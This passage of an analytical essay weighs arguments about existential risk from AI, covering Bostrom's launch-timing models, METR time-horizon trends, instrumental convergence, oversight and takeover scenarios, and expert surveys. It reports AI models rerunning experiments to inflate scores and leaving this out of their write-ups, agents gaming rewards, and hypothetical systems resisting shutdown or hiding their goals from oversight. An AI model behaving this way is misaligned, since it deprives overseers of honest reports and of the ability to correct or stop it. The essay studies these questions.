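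He illustrates it with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time. For humanity, assume a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for the two-century case, but his table and formula give 16.)

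Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People usually think risk is high today because of new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Some writers hope humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they give few details. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. He objects that in this argument the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction think it comes from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it.

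Bostrom's 2013 paper gives reasons to expect a safer future. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet can't kill everyone. An advanced civilization would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers to help it foresee trouble. Superintelligence matters most here, but Thorstad leaves it out, saying in a footnote that whether AI could end the time of perils is too large a question for his paper. His argument is therefore weakest on AI, which might either kill everyone or greatly reduce the other dangers.

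*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that the continuing risk may be much lower than people assume. The British government's Stern Review used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks was at least ten times too high. In Thorstad's simple model, surviving this century is worth about 10 centuries at Stern's rate and 100 at a rate ten times lower. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should average these values rather than the risks, which gives 55 centuries. The most optimistic possibilities have the largest effect on this average. Even a 1% chance that humanity becomes safe and lasts ten million centuries would add 100,000 centuries to the expected future. To bring the value of prevention down to an ordinary level, Thorstad would have to show that a long, safe future is extremely unlikely, but he shows only that nobody has given good evidence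 for it.

### The argument from people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, and he leaves future generations out of the analysis. He doesn't distinguish superintelligence sharply from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Bostrom compares developing AI to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die fairly soon without it. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics of AI development use. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on the dangers of AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,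 and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

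(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At 97%, people have a 97% chance of dying on launch day, but they can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years on average, a gain of two years.

The threshold depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, the inequality becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40 and the highest acceptable risk falls to one third. If each year after the launch is also worth twice as much as a year now, this threshold rises to 66.7%, and the one for the longer lifespan rises to 98.6%.

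### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. Bostrom's next model lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, at a rate of 1/40 or 2.5% per year. Rearranged, his formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

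Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% per year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should therefore wait 9.4 years for it to fall to that level.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Launch at or below |
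|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | 97% |
| 1% | now | now | now | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. His formula gives 31.4, and 14.3 is also his entry for a starting risk of 80%, so it is probably a copying error.)

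A higher starting risk means a longer wait, but the effect of safety progress is less obvious. The longest delays come when progress is slow but still worth having, because people gain little by waiting if research achieves almost nothing and don't need to wait long if it moves very fast. The table also shows that 97% is the right threshold only if safety research achieves nothing at all. If the risk falls by half each year, it is best under the same model to wait until the risk is down to 3.4%.

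Bostrom then adds discounting, because many people care less about benefits in the distant future. A discount of 3% per year makes a life of 1,400 years much less attractive, and by his formula the threshold with no safety progress drops from 97% to about 44%. For a starting risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% per year, his recommendation changes from launching immediately to waiting 612 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 122 years. He concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but 3% is his medium rate, and his table for it has several delays of more than 75 years. When safety progress is slow, the advice depends mainly on assumptions about people's preferences.

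Reluctance to gamble is also a reason to wait. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before.

Bostrom also considers the speed of safety research. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown. In this model the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then delay full release for a few months or a few years. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A further version of the model adds safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait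 if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. That only works if the people in charge are willing to act on the test results.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for everyone moves earlier. It would move later if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, since fewer people would die waiting. Bostrom works out how such a breakthrough would change the delays but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

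### Objections and Bostrom's answers

Häggström says that Bostrom has influenced his views on AI about as much as anyone has. But he reads the 2026 paper as a case for speeding up AI development, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He notes that Bostrom mostly favours hurrying, even though Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could plausibly kill everyone. Häggström is right that immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the model at a 95% risk, but in the basic version this is true only if safety research makes no progress.

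Häggström objects that the paper counts only people now alive and mostly ignores their preferences beyond long and pleasant lives for themselves. He cares about future generations, and that preference appears nowhere in the calculation. Bostrom does discuss people who care about others, but he thinks their concerns roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. This argument leaves out anyone who simply wants humanity to continue.

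A commenter raised the same problem on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, where Bostrom had posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis based on existential risk. He had planned to include one but set it aside because the paper was already too long, and he wrote at the top of the post that the analysis "might never get done". He also replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories are each given some weight, so he wanted to work out what it implies by itself.

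Another commenter argued that the choice of moral view determines the answer in advance. If only living people count and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI. The commenter added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and people today might not exist. Later in the exchange, Bostrom defended working out what follows from different moral positions, which he called standard practice in academic philosophy.

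The two also disagreed about how governments behave. Bostrom thinks policy looks more like concern for present citizens than equal concern for everyone who might ever live, and he points to the debts governments leave to later generations. The commenter replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if nobody now alive suffered for it. Someone else cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not, when asked plainly, find human extinction uniquely bad. But people can find extinction very bad without finding it *uniquely* bad, and they can have some concern for all possible people without being equally concerned for everyone.

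Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't address this. A LessWrong commenter likewise objected that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds, and that his models are about the consequences of a launch, whoever decides. This describes the models fairly, but the comparison still fails because a patient who chooses surgery risks one life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's.

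Averages can also hide who is harmed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would then pass his test, because the average rises from 40 years to 56, even though most people would call the launch mass murder. His calculation also assumes that death is the worst possible result, so it gives no weight to the chance of a permanent AI tyranny.

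The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching immediately and never launching give living people the same average lifespan, assuming that success brings 1,400 years of life and that nobody can make the launch safer by waiting. It doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom tells LessWrong readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not imply any particular policy on its own. For example, he lists many ways that pauses could backfire.

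Häggström calls such disclaimers a deniability clause. He argues that they let Bostrom make a case for speed and then say he was only exploring one moral view. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom said that was plausible. Häggström's complaint has some merit, because the paper often drops the qualification. For example, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy is appropriate only if future people don't count. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom responds that he spent years publishing the other half. He asked whether his critics would also condemn those papers, which take a view even further from how governments make decisions.

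### Haste and caution

The two arguments don't contradict each other, since they count different people, but they require very different reductions in risk to justify a year's delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, a year's delay is justified when it lowers existential risk by more than 62 million divided by 10¹⁶, which is less than one millionth of a percentage point. In the 2026 model, a year's delay at a starting risk of 20% is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, roughly three million times as much.

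The gap narrows if Thorstad is right and humanity faces a 20% risk in every later century, because the future is then worth only about five centuries of human life. With eight billion lives in each century, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.16 of a percentage point to break even. The gap also narrows because delay can itself be dangerous. If other threats carry the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% per year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, each year of waiting has to cut a 20% AI risk by about 0.08 of a point to break even. Both figures are still less than a tenth of the 1.9 points.

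Under maxipok, the best timing is whatever gives the best chance of avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe, so the impersonal argument supports delay only when delay improves that chance. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent end to technological progress. A delay that only shifted the work to less careful developers would also be ruled out. The person-affecting argument can favour long delays too. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, that argument still supports waiting more than nine years.

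## The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom's two arguments about the stakes assume some probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but neither explains why anyone should expect one. He gives his reasons in *Superintelligence*. His case has five steps:

1. People may build a superintelligence.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so such a system could have almost any goal.
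3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A system that gets far enough ahead could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way whatever everyone else does.
5. If its goals conflict with human survival or freedom, it could use that power to cause an existential catastrophe.

These steps cover only what could happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned a similar argument into a forecast in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the report's six claims about the years to 2070. The first three are that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.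 The last three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

AI could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes people using AI to design a pathogen, and harms that build up slowly without any takeover.

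### Could machines far exceed people?

Floridi denies this step because he thinks AI systems act without understanding anything. Researchers can't test a superintelligence because none exists, but they can measure how quickly existing systems are improving.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate this, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. The model may need only minutes, since the hours measure the difficulty of the task.

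In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. If that growth continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in less than two years.

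Even forecasters close to this work have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the record time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The plausible range for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that other ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

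Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it is no reason to discount the recent part, since current models are well past 30 minutes.

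A more serious doubt is whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times what OpenAI had found and 41 times what Google had found. METR's own update points to a similar gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

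This weakness matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research requires judgement about which ideas to pursue. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could make a discovery on their own. It chose a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes, then gave two models that had never seen the technique 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent something as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the original technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better but still didn't match the technique.

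That is good evidence that those models could not replace AI researchers, but the test covers only one discovery. The test is also demanding, because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked, and many people with the same budget would presumably have failed too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on Epoch's own office work in October 2026.

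AI can speed up research without replacing the researchers. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training on its own. Newsroom America reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a possible doubling of the pace of progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic wrote in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

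The danger may not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if people put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy.

### Does intelligence bring good goals?

The second step is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A chess program illustrates this on a small scale. If a programmer reverses how it scores positions, the program will use the same skill to lose.

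Some philosophers reply that a truly intelligent being would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom answers that a machine could know what people consider right, or even what is right, without caring about it. Many people, for example, understand that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

The thesis is therefore plausible, but we can infer little from it about the systems companies will build. Developers train systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking goals at random. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found several optimists who argued that AI lacks the drives behind human aggression because it is designed rather than evolved.

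But an AI system may not end up with the goals its designers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and it collected them and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence making the same kind of mistake. It has to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone tumours in order to test more drugs.

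Thorstad answers that these examples mostly involve simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better, and he expects training on a wide range of situations to make bizarre goals less likely. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

However, a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system will do. In Epoch's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, even though their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Cheating on an experiment is still very far from sacrificing humanity, so Thorstad is right that examples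 like these don't establish misalignment on a catastrophic scale.

### Would a capable system seek power?

People with very different ambitions all find money useful. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that some things are similarly useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal is to solve a mathematics problem has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish the problem once it's off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because it may finish sooner with them.

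Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful but think that the reasons against taking it from people far outweighed its usefulness.

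Whether an AI would cause a catastrophe then depends on how badly misaligned it is. Thorstad's example of a harmless case is a system that values green tea slightly too much. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care very little about disempowering humans, or value something else enough to outweigh that harm. This is a useful correction to arguments that go directly from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". But it is reassuring only if developers can reliably give a system scruples like those that stop people from robbing banks, and check that it has them.

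Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is likely without knowing what an AI wants. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, describes the world as a set of states. An agent moves between them and collects a reward R in each one. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it cares about later rewards. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

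V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has high power when it is a good starting point for many goals. Turner and colleagues prove that, under most ways of assigning the rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice.

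Suppose an agent that cares mainly about the long run can either enter a shutdown state forever or enter a room with three other states and settle in whichever it likes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent prefers the room in the other 18, or 75%. If the room has 99 states, the agent prefers the room in 99% of cases.

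Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he objects to using it as evidence of danger. He argues that the theorem is about keeping options open, and it doesn't follow that an agent would take over the world to do so. In this sense of power, even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off some of an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

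His next objection is that the result depends on how someone chooses to represent the possible states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can count sheep in many different ways. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the same counting method implies that the agent prefers Dreamland 97% of the time. Either adding such states is an easy way to make AI harmless, or a clever agent would see that they all amount to much the same thing. In the second case, the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do.

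Finally, the share of reward functions that favour an outcome is not the probability that an AI will pursue it. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of rearranging his values among them favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Neither his character nor a trained AI's goals are drawn at random from all the possible rearrangements.

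These objections show that the theorem does not prove danger on its own. They are less effective against Carlsmith's forecast, because Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, while Carlsmith needs only some misaligned systems to do so. If companies run thousands of powerful systems for decades, a single badly misaligned one could cause a catastrophe unless people or other AI systems can stop it.

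### Could one system get its way?

In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues that AI will improve gradually and that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long. He also argues that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will filter out the message like spam.

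If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, a developer six months ahead has a system that can handle tasks about three times as long. That is a large commercial advantage, but far from control of the world. Bostrom's step becomes more plausible if the leader can use its AI to do research faster than its rivals, because its lead then grows.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who expects permanent control of AI to be impossible, rejects LeCun's comparison with earlier countermeasures because people can recover from a cyberattack and improve their defences, but could not recover from an existential catastrophe. LeCun's defence also assumes that the protecting systems are trustworthy. If most of them are copies of the same few models, they could share the same faults.

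### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and two other philosophers reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. People who find the danger far-fetched therefore need to explain how humanity will survive, and the philosophers examine four ways this could happen.

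In a technical plateau, scientists never build AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and Floridi's view fits this scenario. Cappelen and colleagues grant that current methods may stall, but they doubt that a barrier would last for thousands of years.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research on advanced AI. Governments would have to agree that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then trust one another not to cheat. A serious accident might persuade them. The Hindenburg disaster helped end airship travel, but cars remain legal even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

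Humanity could also survive through alignment, if powerful AI systems don't want to destroy it. They wouldn't have to be morally good, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would be enough. But such an AI would still need energy and computers, and it might resist attempts to control it. It would also be of little use to the company that built it, so the company would probably build a different one.

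The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues think this fails over long periods, because every safeguard depends on something fallible and small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% per year becomes 63% over a thousand years. To keep the total below 5%, the yearly risk would have to average about 0.005%.

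Destruction requires all four to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply:

P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here f₁ is the chance of no technical plateau, f₂ is the chance of no ban given no plateau, and f₃ and f₄ are the chances that alignment and then oversight fail, each given that everything before it has failed. If each chance is 50%, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each is 90%, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

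| Outlook | No technical plateau | No ban | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes for alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Hopes for a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

(The paper says that the strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their risks of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of about three.)

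Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because anyone who puts it lower has to be implausibly confident on four separate points. If extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of emerging, alignment and oversight together must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the risk at or below 5%.

The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on the list of ways to survive being complete. A fifth way, with a 50% chance of failing if the others failed, would cut the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. The result also depends on how the problem is divided. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% to every question gets 6% from these four questions, but only 1.6% from Carlsmith's six.

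The four failures don't have to be independent, as long as each estimate takes the earlier failures into account. An AI that has learned to hide its goals during training would probably be harder to catch afterwards, so failed alignment is a reason to expect failed oversight. If this raises the last figure in the moderate optimist's row from 50% to 80%, the risk rises to 10%.

The estimate also covers a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. An AI that governed the world but left people largely free in private would not count as destruction. These percentages are therefore not directly comparable with an estimate of the chance of extinction in the next decade.

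### What experts estimate, and why they disagree

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. A different group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

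These answers show that worry about extinction was common among AI researchers, but they are poor measurements of the risk. Publishing good papers on machine learning doesn't make someone good at predicting whether humanity will survive. The survey also predates most of the progress that METR has measured. A more recent estimate, made by Hubinger in September 2026, puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, but it is one researcher's judgement and covers a much shorter period.

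Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study and found two broad outlooks. Some experts see AI as a tool people can control, while others see it as an agent people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance of the arguments may explain some of their confidence, but it is just as possible that people who find the danger implausible don't read about it.

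Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026, and found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared opposing arguments to find the points where each disagreement began. About 40% of these points concerned causes, such as whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one, while 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and only 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

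Guests on one technology podcast don't represent all experts, and they may leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for unstated values by having the models fill in missing premises, so the results depend partly on the models' guesses. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. It brought together 22 people with opposing views for months of structured discussion about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and the discussion did little to bring them closer.

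## Floridi's argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Floridi (2022) argues in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, a reworking of his 2015 essay, that nobody has a reason to expect a superintelligence. He offers no percentage for the risk of an AI catastrophe. He doesn't think AI is trivial, though, and he criticizes both people who dismiss it and people who fear it.

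### Singularitarians and AItheists

Floridi calls people who expect superintelligence "Singularitarians", after the singularity, the supposed point at which machines overtake humanity. He ascribes three dogmas to them:

1. Some form of superintelligence is likely, or at least not impossible, in the future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk that such a machine will dominate it.
3. People alive now have a primary responsibility to make sure that it either never arrives or turns out to be benign.

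The words "or at least not impossible" were not in Floridi's 2015 version, where the first dogma was that superintelligence is "likely to happen in the foreseeable future". The later wording covers far more people, including Floridi, who agrees that superintelligence is not logically impossible. Bostrom is also more cautious than the label suggests. Simeone notes that Bostrom said in a 2015 afterword to *Superintelligence* that he was not arguing that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

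Floridi's "AItheists" reason that AI is just computers, which only rearrange symbols according to rules, and that this can't produce thought or consciousness. They conclude that real AI doesn't exist and so can't cause any problems. Floridi accepts much of the reasoning but rejects the conclusion. His example of an AItheist is the American philosopher John Searle, who argued that someone could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. Floridi agrees with that argument, but Searle took him for a believer in true AI when he reviewed one of Floridi's books in 2014. Floridi complained that the review had missed the point, which was that digital technology has changed friendship, privacy, science, war and political power, whether or not any computer can think.

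In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi describes how Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the animal kingdom, and Freud from the centre of rationality. He thinks the work Alan Turing began has also removed them from the centre of the world of information, because people are no longer the only agents that can carry out complicated tasks.

### Reasons not to expect a superintelligence

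Floridi's main argument is that an event can be possible without being plausible. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could prove that it wasn't there, but that wouldn't justify believing in it. Floridi puts superintelligence in the same class. It is possible in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. He gives the example that you could be the first immortal human, which is no reason to act as if you will live forever.

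This is a good answer to anyone who says only that we should prepare for superintelligence because nobody can rule it out. By that logic, Floridi says, people should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. But Bostrom and Carlsmith offer further arguments. Superintelligence also differs from the teapot because several rich companies are trying to build machines that can do everything people do, and their systems keep improving. This progress may be what Floridi asks for, something in computer science that would make superintelligence "even remotely plausible".

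Some people also argue that the human brain proves intelligence is physically possible. In a 2024 interview, Floridi replied that nature also made the solar system, which nobody can build. But nobody can build a solar system because of its size, and a brain weighs only about 1.5 kilograms. He also said that neuroscientists know very little about how the brain works. That would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to copy the brain, but on Floridi's own account of AI, they don't.

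**Growth curves.** People who expect superintelligence often point to exponential growth, such as the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 by 2014, so turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is roughly right. Growth of just under 1% a year would produce a 130-pound turkey in 150 years and one about thirty times as heavy as the Earth in 6,000. Real turkeys will stop growing long before that, and Floridi points out that technology can follow the same S-shaped curve:

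x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve looks almost exactly like unlimited exponential growth. Early data therefore provide very little information about the ceiling, because the early part of the curve stays practically the same if the ceiling is ten times higher and the halfway point comes later by (ln 10)/k. For something that doubles every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, that delay is only a year.

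Floridi is right that exponential growth ends, but his conclusion requires it to end before AI becomes dangerous. He names a physical limit for transistors, which melt if they get too small. For AI, he points to the mathematical limits on what any computer can calculate. But he doesn't show that people can exceed those limits, or that a machine would have to exceed them to outperform people.

Floridi says that today's machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding more zeros achieves nothing. This assumes what he needs to prove. If intelligence means understanding, today's machines may well have none, but a brain understands things even though none of its billions of neurons does so alone. If intelligence means the ability to get things done, the amount isn't zero, since Floridi himself writes that machines do more and more things better than people.

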